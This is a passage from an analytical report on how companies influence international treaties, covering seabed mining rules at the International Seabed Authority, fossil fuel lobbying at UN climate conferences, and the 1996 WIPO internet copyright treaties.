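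Contractors also need a sponsoring state, a member of the Authority that takes responsibility for their conduct. Nauru, a Pacific island state since renamed Naoero, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML). Both are subsidiaries of The Metals Company. Sponsorship can give a company a chance to speak at the Authority's meetings. In February 2019 Gerard Barron, the chief executive of the firm that became The Metals Company, addressed the Council from Nauru's seat.

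The draft rules may restrict small states' sponsorship of foreign-owned subsidiaries. The convention requires a sponsor to have "effective control" over its contractor but does not define the term. An economic reading would require the sponsor to be the state whose nationals own and direct the company. A regulatory reading, which suits these small states, would require only that the company be registered in the sponsoring state and subject to its laws. Delegates made progress in July 2026 by looking at the facts of each relationship, but they did not agree on a definition. A clause on statements of liability from parent companies is also unsettled, and it matters to any firm that holds its contracts through subsidiaries.

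Contractors can comment when the Authority consults outsiders on its drafts, but their right to attend meetings in their own name has been disputed. Blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026), citing the environmental group WWF, reported that mining companies received provisional observer status at the July session. WWF called this the wrong signal while the Authority was investigating contractors. The previous year's Assembly president had recorded an understanding that contractors could attend as observers in 2027 on the same terms as other outsiders. Some delegates questioned that record, but the current president found it accurate.

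Nothing in the drafts suggests that companies control the text. In March 2025 delegates agreed that the rules should prevent "harmful effects" on the sea. The earlier draft had referred to "serious harm", which covers fewer effects. One dispute still open in 2026 is over an "outcome-based" approach, in which the rules set a result and the contractor chooses the method. Nauru and the Enterprise's interim head support it. African countries accept it only alongside minimum requirements, because a regulator with few inspectors can check a required procedure more easily than an effect on the ocean floor.

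### Site data and the two-year rule

The most serious accusation against the Authority's staff concerns the reserved areas. NORI and TOML obtained exploration contracts in 2011 and 2012, each for about 75,000 square kilometers, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*, a legal commentary. Their areas came from the reserved half of sites that earlier applicants had surveyed. In August 2022 the *New York Times* reported, citing internal documents and interviews, that starting in 2007, Authority officials had given data on some of the most valuable reserved tracts to executives behind the venture. The Authority and the company denied wrongdoing.

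Developing states sponsored both subsidiaries, as the rules for reserved areas require. But if the report is right, the regulator gave a foreign company information that most developing countries lacked and that the company could use to choose a site. The money from any mine would go mainly to that company's investors. This case is closer to favoritism by officials than to capture through lobbying, although both can give one firm an unfair advantage.

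In 2021 Nauru used another provision of the 1994 Agreement on the company's behalf. If a state tells the Council that one of its companies intends to apply to mine, the Council must finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and receives an application, it must still consider and provisionally approve it, using the convention and whatever rules and principles exist. The provision was meant to stop opponents of mining from blocking it by never finishing the rules.

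Nauru's request took effect on 9 July 2021, which gave the Council two years to finish the rules. Before the deadline, the Council drafted a decision that let companies apply from 9 July 2023 and gave the secretariat three working days to inform the Council of an application. The rules were still unfinished when the deadline passed, and delegates disagreed about what "provisionally approve" obliged them to do and whether they could delay approval. In July 2023 the Council stated that mining should not begin without rules and set 2025 as its new target for finishing them. NORI never applied under the rule.

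The deadline put pressure on the negotiators, but it did not lead to a finished code. In July 2026 Nauru's delegation complained that, five years after it had invoked the rule, there was still no date for completing one.

### The contractors' case and the critics'

The contractors say they kept their side of a bargain. The 1994 Agreement promised private access under predictable rules. In The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), Barron said NORI and TOML had invested hundreds of millions of dollars on the understanding that the rules would be fair. Nauru argues that neither the convention nor the 1994 Agreement provides for a moratorium, and that precaution does not justify an indefinite ban. Japan, another sponsor of exploration, said the convention requires the Authority to produce mining rules. The United States, an observer, warned that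 excessive delay had real risks and asked for rules that would not unfairly benefit state-subsidized companies.

Contractors also claim an environmental benefit. The Metals Company has repeatedly argued that nodules could supply battery metals with less damage than mines on land, since nodules lie on the seabed and need no blasting or digging. Companies have also paid for much of the research on this part of the ocean, so a ban that ended exploration could slow the research that critics want.

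Critics first point to the state of that science. One study of a Metals Company test found that collecting nodules could reduce the abundance and diversity of seabed life by 30 percent, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Can nations agree how to mine the sea?*. Sponges, corals and other animals live on the nodules, which take millions of years to form, so mining permanently removes their habitat. Advocates from the Pacific also fear that sediment plumes would harm the plankton on which fish depend, and they want the rules to recognize their cultural ties to the ocean. Frank Murphy of French Polynesia told Grist, in *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*, that the advocates' earlier additions to the draft had all been removed and that this could happen again.

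Critics also doubt that seabed mining would earn humankind much money. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited a study that estimated mines on land could lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority would earn. If that is right, the Authority could not both compensate developing countries that mine on land and share a profit with everyone else. The estimate depends on future metal prices and on how much seabed mining takes place.

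By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause. The contractors' strongest complaint is about uncertainty, much of which a finished code with strict limits would resolve. Such a code would address the critics' strongest complaint, about irreversible harm, only if the limits rested on better data than the Authority now has.

### The application under US law

In late March 2025, a day before the Council's spring session ended, The Metals Company announced that its US subsidiary would apply to mine under the 1980 act, bypassing the treaty. Mining firms had lobbied for such a law in the 1970s as a stopgap until a treaty arrived. President Donald Trump ordered faster permits on 24 April, and the company applied that month to mine about 25,000 square kilometers.

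NOAA then changed its rules on 21 January 2026 to let applicants seek an exploration license and a mining permit together. Previously, they had to explore first. The next day, the subsidiary filed a combined application for about 65,000 square kilometers, part of which overlaps the areas that NORI and TOML hold under Authority contracts, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). NOAA found the application complete that spring. In May it certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometers. At least three other companies have applied for exploration licenses.

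The United States argues that mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas, and that Part XI is a contract that binds only its members. Most members of the Authority say that no state may take minerals from the seabed except through the Authority. Applications under US law cover about 80,000 square kilometers that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise. In July 2026 the members discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, for an opinion on unilateral mining, but could not agree on whether to ask or what to ask.

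Greenpeace accused the company of using data collected under its Authority contracts to support the US application. The company does not hide the connection: according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*, it based the application on more than a decade of studies by itself and its partners, and Barron credited 15 years of work. They disagree over whether a contractor may use what it learned under one system to get a permit from another. The Authority gave NORI and TOML the exclusive right to explore their areas, so Greenpeace has a fair point about where the company's advantage came from.

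The US plan led the Authority to examine its contractors. In January 2026 Secretary-General Leticia Carvalho wrote to all 21 to ask about anything that might breach their obligations. All reported no problems, but two called the request unlawful because the Legal and Technical Commission already had a procedure for checking compliance. *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes the inquiry largely to The Metals Company's plans.

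NORI and TOML took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber in May, seeking to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to give both companies enough information to respond. *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026), from the Pacific news service PINA, reports that the Nauru government described the ruling as a decision in NORI's favor. However, the orders were provisional and did not decide whether either company had broken its contract.

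Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract for five years, along with a German and a Chinese one. Several governments insisted that the extension implied nothing about NORI's compliance. Greenpeace warned that companies would take the lack of consequences as permission to bypass the Authority. For now, The Metals Company can keep its rights under the international system while seeking a permit outside it.

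The US route also gave the Authority a reason to hurry. In March 2026 Carvalho called agreement "absolutely existential" and aimed to finish the code by the end of the year, after earlier saying it could take several years. The July session made progress on test mining and rules against monopolies, but talks on the code will continue into 2027. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, which wants a moratorium, doubts that a finished code would bring back companies that have turned to the United States.

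On 9 November 2026 The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on its license and permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 percent that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Approval would not end the legal risk, because the 1980 act lets anyone sue NOAA or the permit holder in a federal court in Washington if the permit may harm their legal interests.

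## The climate treaties: fossil fuel companies as opponents, advisers and delegates

The seabed mining companies wanted a treaty that would let them start a new business, whereas fossil fuel companies have faced climate talks that could shrink their existing one. Burning coal, oil and gas releases most of the carbon dioxide that people add to the atmosphere, so strict climate targets mean selling less of these fuels or capturing the carbon dioxide. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of more than 450 campaign groups, reported in its release *Fossil fuel companies attending recent U.N. climate talks* (2025) that 90 of the companies represented at the previous four conferences produce nearly 60 percent of the world's oil and gas.

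Governments have signed three main climate treaties. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change commits its members to prevent dangerous climate change but sets no binding limits on emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to cut their emissions by an average of at least 5 percent from 1990 levels. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every country sets its own target. The members of these treaties meet each year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP.

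### What the companies know

Officials can estimate the carbon dioxide from burning fuel without much help from the companies. They multiply the amount of each fuel used in a country by a standard factor, about 56 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule of energy for natural gas and about 95 for ordinary coal. Governments already collect the fuel figures for taxes and energy statistics.

Governments depend more on companies for data on methane, the main component of natural gas, which escapes from wells, valves and pipelines. For official inventories, they have usually estimated these leaks by multiplying the number of pieces of equipment by an average leak rate. In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues measured emissions at US oil and gas sites and estimated that the industry's total was about 60 percent higher than the government's figure.

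Carbon capture also requires the industry's knowledge. A company separates carbon dioxide from other gases and pumps it into deep rock, where it may stay or leak out through faults and old wells. The people who have drilled there know the rock best. In 2011, governments agreed on how carbon capture projects could earn credits under the Kyoto Protocol, and they required monitoring for at least 20 years after the credits stopped.

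A carbon credit represents one tonne of emissions that a project avoided. Its value depends on the accuracy of the baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. If a plant emits 60,000 tonnes against a baseline of 100,000, it earns 40,000 credits. If it would have emitted only 70,000 tonnes without the project, 30,000 of those credits represent no avoided emissions. The plant's managers know the true figure better than anyone and gain by overstating it.

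The Kyoto Protocol's credit system showed how costly such ignorance can be. Refrigerant factories earned credits for destroying a waste gas called HFC-23. Michael Wara, a legal scholar, estimated in 2007 that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for cuts that cost less than €100 million to make. That profit gave factories a reason to produce extra waste gas just to destroy it.

### The Global Climate Coalition and the US Senate

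US companies and trade associations in oil, coal, electricity and car making formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose binding limits on emissions. Its public campaign stressed the uncertainty of the science. In a 1995 draft paper, its own technical advisers doubted that models could predict how much the climate would change, but wrote that the potential effect of human emissions on climate was "well established and cannot be denied". The coalition left this conclusion out of its public campaign. The *New York Times* published the draft in 2009.

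By 1997 the coalition was urging President Bill Clinton not to sign a treaty in Kyoto. The Los Angeles Times article *Showdown at Global Warming Summit* (1997) reported that the coalition had paid for a $13 million advertising campaign, as much as Greenpeace spent in a year. The newspaper also credited the coalition with helping to persuade Congress to reject any agreement that did not make developing countries cut their emissions too.

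The Senate had taken that position on 25 July 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska. The Byrd–Hagel resolution advised the president not to sign any agreement that bound industrialized countries unless it also set limits for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy. The demand for limits on developing countries conflicted with the 1995 negotiating mandate, in which governments had agreed that the talks would add no new commitments for those countries.

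The resolution was not legally binding, but it showed that the protocol had no chance of winning a two-thirds vote there. Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 and never submitted it to the Senate for ratification. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

It is difficult to say how much of this the coalition caused. The coal miners' union also opposed the treaty, and some senators who wanted a climate agreement voted for the resolution. De Pryck, Viola and colleagues (2025), in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, cite research that attributes the US failure to ratify almost entirely to conflicts within the executive branch and the legislature. In talking points for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition, State Department staff attributed Bush's decision partly to the coalition's input. Officials often flatter the people they are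 about to meet, so the talking points are better evidence of access than of influence.

The coalition lost BP and Shell in the late 1990s, then Ford and other large members, and it closed in 2002.

### Lobbyists and oil-exporting states

Don Pearlman, a lawyer and former US Interior Department official, lobbied at the negotiations for oil, gas and power companies, and he would not name his clients. Chemnick (2018), in *Oil kingdom and a ‘high priest’ stall action for 30 years*, describes him meeting diplomats from Saudi Arabia and other Arab states in hallways and hotel lobbies, giving them talking points and proposing text. Pearlman realized early that Saudi Arabia would defend fossil fuels more reliably than the US government.

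Pearlman also wrote proposed amendments for Kuwait's delegation, the Los Angeles Times reported from Kyoto. By then the organizers had closed negotiating sessions to everyone except officials because lobbyists had been so heavily involved in earlier meetings, but the consultations continued. Malaysia's chief delegate described a meeting at which a Middle Eastern delegate asked to delay a vote while he went to the bathroom. The chair sent an escort with him, and the escort found Pearlman waiting outside.

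These accounts show that a lobbyist drafted text for a state. They do not show which of his words, if any, entered the protocol.

The draft rules of procedure would have let the conference decide by a large majority vote if it could not reach consensus. For two years before Kyoto, OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, blocked rules on how many votes an agreement needed. Observers suspected that Pearlman had devised the tactic, but an OPEC official said only that he often exchanged views with its representatives.

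Farhana Yamin, who was working with small island states, gave Chemnick a different explanation. She had mentioned at a briefing that the islands' proposal would pass more easily without consensus. Saudi delegates heard her and later insisted on consensus. Yamin thought they would have worked it out eventually. They had an obvious reason to want the veto that consensus would give them, so they didn't need a lobbyist to suggest it.

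Members have never adopted the voting rule, so nearly every decision still requires consensus. Transparency International's *Fossil fuel interests are undermining UN climate negotiations* argues that fossil fuel interests embedded rules in the convention that let single countries block progress. This fairly describes what oil-exporting governments did, but the evidence that private companies did it is much weaker.

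Saudi Arabia's influence on the wording is easier to trace. Its negotiators got the 1992 convention to mention developing countries that would bear a "disproportionate or abnormal burden" under it, and they used this wording to demand compensation for lost oil revenue. The Kyoto Protocol provided no compensation, but it required its members to try to minimize the economic harm that climate policies caused such countries. Saleemul Huq, a Bangladeshi climate specialist, said that linking lost oil sales to aid for adapting to climate change hampered poor countries for years.

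The political scientist Joanna Depledge, who has studied this conduct most closely, argued in *Striving for No* (2008) that a delegation may negotiate to prevent an agreement, contrary to the usual assumption that everyone wants one. Such a delegation has great power when decisions require consensus, because it loses nothing if the talks fail. *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), which she wrote with two colleagues for CSSN, a network of climate social scientists, found that Saudi envoys were among the most active in every part of the talks and that promoting carbon capture had become a priority for them.

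Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture fit this case poorly. The Saudi government owns the oil company, and its oil ministry long ran climate policy, so there was no separate regulator for the industry to capture. Pearlman supplied skill and labor to governments that already agreed with him. Hall and Deardorff thought most lobbying works this way.

### Support for carbon markets

After Kyoto, many companies stopped opposing the idea of a treaty and tried to shape its methods. *The Global Climate Change Lobby*, an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), found that lobbyists at the time of the 2009 Copenhagen talks no longer relied on broad attacks on the science and were instead working to dilute the planned treaty.

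Companies also formed the International Emissions Trading Association (IETA) in 1999 to promote carbon markets. In 2015 six European oil and gas companies, including BP, Shell and Total, asked governments to put a price on carbon. A carbon price would raise the cost of their products, but it could help companies that sell gas because it would raise the cost of coal more. Coal releases much more carbon dioxide than gas for the same energy.

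Article 6 is the provision of the Paris Agreement that is easiest to trace to an industry source. It lets one country count emission cuts made in another towards its own target, provided the two do not both count the same cut. In 2014 IETA published draft wording that would have let countries transfer parts of their national contributions, with matching entries in both countries' accounts. In 2018 David Hone, Shell's chief climate adviser, told an audience at the climate conference that the company could take some credit for Article 6, and that many elements of the draft appeared in the agreement.

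The earlier draft is better evidence than Hone's account, because he had a reason to boast. The final text adopted the draft's main idea but left out the central transfer system that IETA wanted. However, governments also had their own sources for the idea. The Kyoto Protocol already allowed emissions trading, and Brazil and the European Union made a joint proposal on markets during the Paris conference. The industry helped put the idea forward, but Article 6 might well exist without its help.

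Article 6 does not clearly weaken the Paris Agreement, because its ban on double counting protects the climate as well as the market. Companies can do more harm by influencing the detailed rules that follow, for example by securing generous baselines for carbon credits.

The Paris Agreement does not mention coal, oil or gas. Oil companies had reason to want this, but so did every oil-exporting state, and nobody has traced the omission to a company. The decision that governments adopted in Dubai in 2023 called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems and listed carbon capture among the technologies to speed up. During the conference, OPEC's secretary general had urged member states to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels rather than emissions. Saudi Arabia and many oil companies had both promoted carbon capture, so it is also not possible to say whose lobbying put it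 in the decision.

### Counting lobbyists at the conferences

Since 2021, Kick Big Polluters Out has counted fossil fuel lobbyists at each annual conference. The table shows its counts, as reported by Downie (2025) in *Brazil is trying to stop fossil fuel interests derailing COP30*, by Global Witness in *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*, and by the coalition itself.

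| Conference | Lobbyists counted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 | 503 | First count |
| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | 636 | |
| Dubai, 2023 | More than 2,450 | Participants first had to state whom they represented |
| Baku, 2024 | 1,773 | |
| Belém, 2025 | 1,602 | Non-government participants first asked to name their funders |
| Antalya, 2026 | No comparable total | Campaigners selected 103 groups by their lobbying records |

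The number of lobbyists almost quadrupled in Dubai, partly because the new disclosure rule revealed people who would previously have attended unnoticed. The conference was also exceptionally large, with more than 97,000 participants. Attendance fell afterwards, but lobbyists' share of participants rose from about 2.5 percent in Dubai to 3.4 percent in Baku and nearly 4 percent in Belém.

Kick Big Polluters Out's *KBPO’s fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025) explains how the coalition identifies lobbyists. Researchers go through the UN's provisional list of participants line by line, and a script flags people identified in earlier years. A person counts as a lobbyist if the delegation they attend with, or any employer they have disclosed, is a fossil fuel company or an association that such companies help to run. Fact-checkers then review the results. The coalition names the organizations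 but not the individuals.

The choice of which organizations to count greatly affects the total. The Belém total included 148 people who attended with the International Chamber of Commerce. According to e-mc2.gr's *Fossil fuel lobbyists outnumber all Cop30 delegations except Brazil, report says*, the chamber replied that only three of them came from fossil fuel companies. The total also included 60 people with Abeeólica, Brazil's wind power association. Without those 60 and the chamber's other 145, the total would be 1,397. The coalition answers that people who accept a badge from a group that promotes fossil fuels have chosen to associate with it.

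The method also misses anyone who conceals a link to an oil company. Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30* found that more than half of the delegation members at Belém withheld or obscured their affiliations.

Many of the lobbyists at Belém got their badges from governments. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025) reports that 599 had "party overflow" badges, which governments give to people outside their official teams, and 164 had government badges. If the two groups don't overlap, governments let in 763 lobbyists, nearly half the total. France brought 22, including the chief executive of TotalEnergies. Japan brought 33, and Norway 17, including six senior executives of its state-controlled oil company, Equinor.

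Counts of fossil fuel lobbyists in the same delegations can differ. Friends of the Earth Europe's *EU Commission keeps oil and gas lobbyists away from COP30* listed nine EU governments that together brought 84 fossil fuel lobbyists to Belém. Transparency International's *COP Talks* found 63 people with fossil fuel links in nine EU delegations, most of whom worked for utilities, finance or infrastructure firms rather than oil and gas producers. The European Commission brought only people from EU institutions.

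For the Antalya conference, scheduled for 9 to 20 November 2026, the coalition changed its method. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) covers 103 companies and associations with poor scores from InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates corporate lobbying on climate policy. These groups sent 501 delegates: 222 had overflow badges, 203 came through non-governmental organizations, 45 were guests of Türkiye, the host, and 31 were on official national delegations. The list includes Amazon and food companies but leaves out any oil company with a better score, so the total is not comparable with the earlier figure of 1,602.

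*Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Italy brought 50 fossil fuel representatives to Antalya, up from 12 at Belém. *COP31* (Gulati, 2026) reports that 43 of the 218 business participants in the delegation of Australia, which presided over the negotiations, had links to the fossil fuel sector.

None of these figures measures influence. Kick Big Polluters Out accepts that nobody can track what a person does at a conference. Some of the people it counts may spend two weeks at trade fairs and receptions, while a single adviser inside a delegation may rewrite a clause. Pearlman, for example, would have counted as one person at Kyoto. Numbers still matter because the conferences hold many meetings at once and do not limit the size of delegations. De Pryck and colleagues point out that poor countries often cannot staff parallel meetings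 and struggle most when talks run into the night.

### Disclosure and conflicts of interest

Since 2023 participants have had to state whom they represent. For Belém, they also had to give their role and their relationship to the organization they represented. Participants who did not come with a government were expected to name who paid for their attendance and to confirm that their aims matched the convention's. People with government badges, including 164 lobbyists, were exempt from this. That is a serious gap, because they can enter meetings that observers cannot.

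The older requirement has gaps too. According to Transparency International's analysis, 19 percent of people on national delegations in Antalya did not disclose their relationship with the delegation. The figure is 42 percent if it includes those who described themselves only as guests.

Transparency International's *COP30 talks at risk* proposed that governments pledge to keep people with direct ties to fossil fuels and other polluting industries off their delegations, restrict overflow badges and publish full lists of delegates in advance. Campaigners also want binding rules on conflicts of interest, like those that protect tobacco policy from cigarette makers. Kick Big Polluters Out says that countries with more than 70 percent of the world's population have asked for conflicts of interest to be addressed. The talks still lacked such safeguards when the Antalya conference began, according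 to Transparency International's *COP31 begins with trust at stake as integrity safeguards remain missing*.

The companies argue that a workable transition needs them. In Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), an unnamed representative of a large oil company said the industry took part to help develop practical alternatives through an inclusive process. The International Chamber of Commerce says it does not speak for any one sector. At Kyoto, an American Petroleum Institute official said Pearlman's critics were uncomfortable because he knew so much about the issues and the process.

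The argument that treaty-makers need companies' expertise is strongest for methane, carbon storage and credit baselines, where companies hold data that officials lack. It is weaker for the size or speed of emission cuts, where the companies' special knowledge mostly concerns their own costs. It also does not explain why company staff need government badges, since experts on carbon storage can submit papers and answer questions as observers, in public and under their employers' names.

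A ban on companies would require officials to decide whether a chamber of commerce, a wind power association or a utility that burns gas counts as a fossil fuel interest. States that own oil companies could still send company staff as civil servants, and those states have done most of the documented blocking. Requiring full disclosure from everyone attending on a government badge would be easier to agree on and would let other delegations see who might be behind a proposal, but it would not remove the veto that consensus gives to oil-exporting states.

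## The 1996 WIPO internet treaties: copyright owners against telephone and online companies

Large companies opposed each other in the 1996 talks on digital copyright, whereas fossil fuel companies in the climate talks mostly faced opposition from governments and campaigners. Film studios, record labels and software publishers wanted strong rights over copying on the internet. Telephone companies, online services and makers of recorders and computers feared that they would have to pay for what their customers copied.

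WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, held the talks in Geneva from 2 to 20 December 1996, with delegates from about 160 countries. They adopted two agreements, often called the internet treaties. The WIPO Copyright Treaty covers authors' works, including books, films and software. The WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty covers performers and the producers of sound recordings.

### Copying on computer networks

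Copyright gives authors control over the reproduction of their works. The main international copyright agreement, the Berne Convention, dates from 1886, and its members had last revised it in 1971, before people owned personal computers. By the 1990s anyone with a computer could make a perfect copy of a recording and send it abroad at almost no cost. According to Schiesel (1996), in *Global Agreement Reached To Widen Law On Copyright*, US software publishers estimated their yearly piracy losses at $13 billion, and record companies estimated theirs at up to $2 billion. Little of the music piracy took place on the internet.

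Networks cannot work without copying. When someone opens a web page, the data pass through a chain of machines that each store them briefly before sending them on. The reader's computer then holds the page in its working memory to display it. If every copy needed the copyright owner's permission, the reader, the telephone company and the online service could all be liable for a page that someone else had posted unlawfully.

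Carriers and computer companies understood the internet better than most delegates. According to *Time and Space* (Nimmer, 1998), the government experts who prepared the talks specialized in copyright, not the internet. Nimmer attended for the United States Telephone Association, so he had a reason to stress the point, but governments did tend to send officials from the ministry that handled copyright.

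### The two coalitions

*Information Activism in the First Digital Copyright Decade* (Bello and Aufderheide, 2020) reconstructs the American side of the dispute from interviews and a private archive. Copyright owners formed the Creative Incentive Coalition, which included the film, recording and publishing associations, Viacom, and two software trade associations.

The Digital Future Coalition, which had 42 member organizations at its peak, opposed the copyright owners. It brought together libraries, law professors, computer companies and makers of video recorders. The recorder makers wanted to keep the protection of a 1984 US Supreme Court ruling that Sony was not liable for its customers' home taping. Computer companies were divided. Microsoft, IBM and Adobe sided with the studios because people copied their programs. Sun Microsystems and others wanted to remain free to study rivals' programs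 so that their own products would work with them.

Telephone companies and online services such as America Online lobbied through their own Ad Hoc Copyright Group, which cooperated with the Digital Future Coalition until 1998. The two industries had the same interest in this dispute, although Google and the telephone operators opposed each other in 2012.

Twelve of the 18 people whom Bello and Aufderheide interviewed had led the Digital Future Coalition, so their account probably gives it more credit than its opponents would.

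### From the White Paper to Geneva

In 1993 the Clinton administration set up a task force on what it called the information superhighway. Bruce Lehman, head of the US Patent and Trademark Office, led the task force's work on intellectual property. Park (1996) pointed out in *Digital Agenda* that Lehman had earlier lobbied for the copyright industry. Bello and Aufderheide report that media company lawyers, especially from Disney, helped substantially with the task force's first paper in 1994.

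The final version, the White Paper of September 1995, recommended new laws to strengthen copyright on digital networks. Law professor Pamela Samuelson, in *The Copyright Grab*, called it a giveaway to the administration's supporters in the copyright industry. She warned that online services would have to search their customers' files. Lawmakers objected to the treatment of temporary copies, and the bill based on the White Paper stalled in Congress.

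By then the administration had taken similar proposals to WIPO. In *Summary of International Copyright and IP Activities*, written before the Geneva conference, Jaszi (2001) objected that the United States was seeking agreements on matters where Congress had not legislated and American copyright specialists were deeply divided. Samuelson told Schiesel that the US delegation had tried "an end run around Congress".

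A treaty can help officials pass a law that legislators have resisted, because supporters can then present the law as an international duty. The Copyright Treaty also allows no reservations, so legislators cannot reject one clause and accept the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Meeting Takes Copyright Law to Digital Age* reported on the opening day that ratification would improve the stalled bill's chances. Lehman later told Bello and Aufderheide that he had gone to Geneva expressly to justify new legislation at home.

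He also told Schiesel that the treaty would give international recognition to rights that already existed in US law. American companies sold films, music and software abroad, where US law could not protect them. This was a good reason to seek a right over online distribution, but a poor one to revive a rule on temporary copies that had just met resistance in Congress.

### Lobbying at the conference

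US officials briefed American lobbyists at 8:30 every morning in a room across the street from the conference. Nimmer recalled that a disproportionate number of the observer groups came from the United States, including almost all the telecommunications groups. Lobbyists spent much of their time outside the main meeting room, waiting to speak to delegates.

Seth Greenstein represented both the recorder makers and the Digital Future Coalition. He met the copyright owners' lobbyists, kept in touch with the US delegation and looked for support among developing countries and other delegations. Telephone company lobbyists joined nightly calls with the coalition's members. Greenstein asked governments to keep a balance between owners and users, not to reject the treaty, and reported home that South Africa, Korea, Singapore, Australia, Germany and Norway had taken up the theme.

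The coalition's allies also worked through the US government. Adam Eisgrau, who lobbied for libraries, recalled that Lehman ended the US delegation's last speech by praising fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Eisgrau said Lehman was following White House instructions.

### What changed between the draft and the treaties

The chairman of WIPO's expert committees, Jukka Liedes of Finland, issued draft texts in August 1996. The table compares them with the results in December.

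| Subject | Draft, August 1996 | Result, December 1996 | Main supporters of the draft | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary copies | Authors' control over reproduction includes temporary copies; states may make exceptions | Article deleted; a statement treats digital storage as reproduction | US and European governments, copyright owners | Carriers, online services, computer companies, libraries |
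| Communication to the public | A right over online, on-demand access | Right kept; a statement excludes merely providing physical facilities | US and European governments, copyright owners | Carriers objected to the possible liability, not to the right itself |
| Technical locks | Ban on devices mainly meant for breaking locks, or mainly having that effect | General duty to provide effective protection | US government, copyright owners | Makers of recorders and computers, libraries |
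| Databases | Separate treaty protecting the contents of databases | No treaty | US and European governments, database owners | Scientists, journalists, libraries, many governments |

Temporary copies caused the most serious dispute. Article 7 of WIPO's *Basic Proposal for the Substantive Provisions of the Treaty on Certain Questions* (1996) would have extended authors' control to direct and indirect reproduction, "whether permanent or temporary". States could have exempted copies that were transient or served only to display a work, but only if the underlying use was lawful. That exemption would have been little help to a telephone company, which cannot tell whether a file passing through its network is a pirated song.

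Liedes based the article largely on a European proposal. The European Community had wanted to keep the Berne Convention's wording and record an understanding that permanent or temporary storage in an electronic medium counted as reproduction. Several governments then asked for a treaty article with the same content. The copyright owners' position therefore had support from governments outside the United States.

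Schiesel credited telephone companies, internet providers and free speech advocates with persuading negotiators to delete the wording in an "11th-hour deal". The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations also recorded, in *WIPO Copyright Treaty (WCT) (1996) and WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty (WPPT)* (1998), that carriers and internet providers generally objected to the article and that delegates dropped it as part of a compromise. These two independent accounts match a documented change in the text, which is good evidence of the carriers' influence.

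In place of the article, delegates adopted an agreed statement, a note on how to interpret the treaty. Under the statement, storing a work "in digital form in an electronic medium" is reproduction. The wording resembles the European proposal but omits "permanent or temporary", so the dispute over temporary copies continued. The European Commission (1998) maintained that such copies were still subject to the Berne Convention's test of whether they harmed the owner's economic interests. The carriers kept an explicit rule on temporary copies out of the treaty but did not win an exemption.

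Copyright owners fared better on communication to the public. Article 8 gives authors control over online services that let people choose when and where to receive a work. The agreed statement attached to it adds that the "mere provision of physical facilities" for a communication "does not in itself amount to communication" (WIPO, 1996). A telephone company therefore does not communicate a film to the public merely by carrying it over its lines.

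The Senate committee later summarized this as meaning that providing facilities was not infringement, which goes further than the wording. National law could still hold a company liable for knowingly helping a customer to infringe. It was also unclear whether a company that stored customers' files provided only physical facilities. Liedes, the chairman, had already written in his notes to the draft that providing server space or connections was not the act that mattered, so the carriers probably gained a more formal version of an idea he had already accepted.

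The draft rule on technical locks threatened a different group of companies. These locks are software or circuitry that stops people from copying or opening a work. The draft would have required states to ban devices whose primary purpose or effect was to defeat one. A recorder or computer with many lawful uses might fail that test if a court decided its main effect was to get around a lock. Greenstein argued that similar wording in the stalled US bill had also endangered fair use and legitimate products. He reported that the standard had recently met little dissent except from three observer groups, but that many delegations now saw the danger.

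The final Article 11 requires "adequate and effective legal protection" against breaking locks and leaves the method to each state. It covers locks against acts that neither the author nor the law permits, so a state could let people break a lock to make a lawful quotation. Greenstein's daily reports are useful evidence because he wrote them at the time, although he was also reporting success to the groups he represented.

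The database treaty would have protected collections of facts, which US copyright law generally does not. It aimed to reward companies that had paid to gather and arrange information. Scientists feared they would have to pay to reuse research data, and the president of the American Physical Society asked the Commerce Department to defer the talks. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Controversial database copyright treaty rejected*, journalists also objected. James Love, a consumer advocate, said that under the treaty nobody could publish a baseball player's career batting average without the league's permission.

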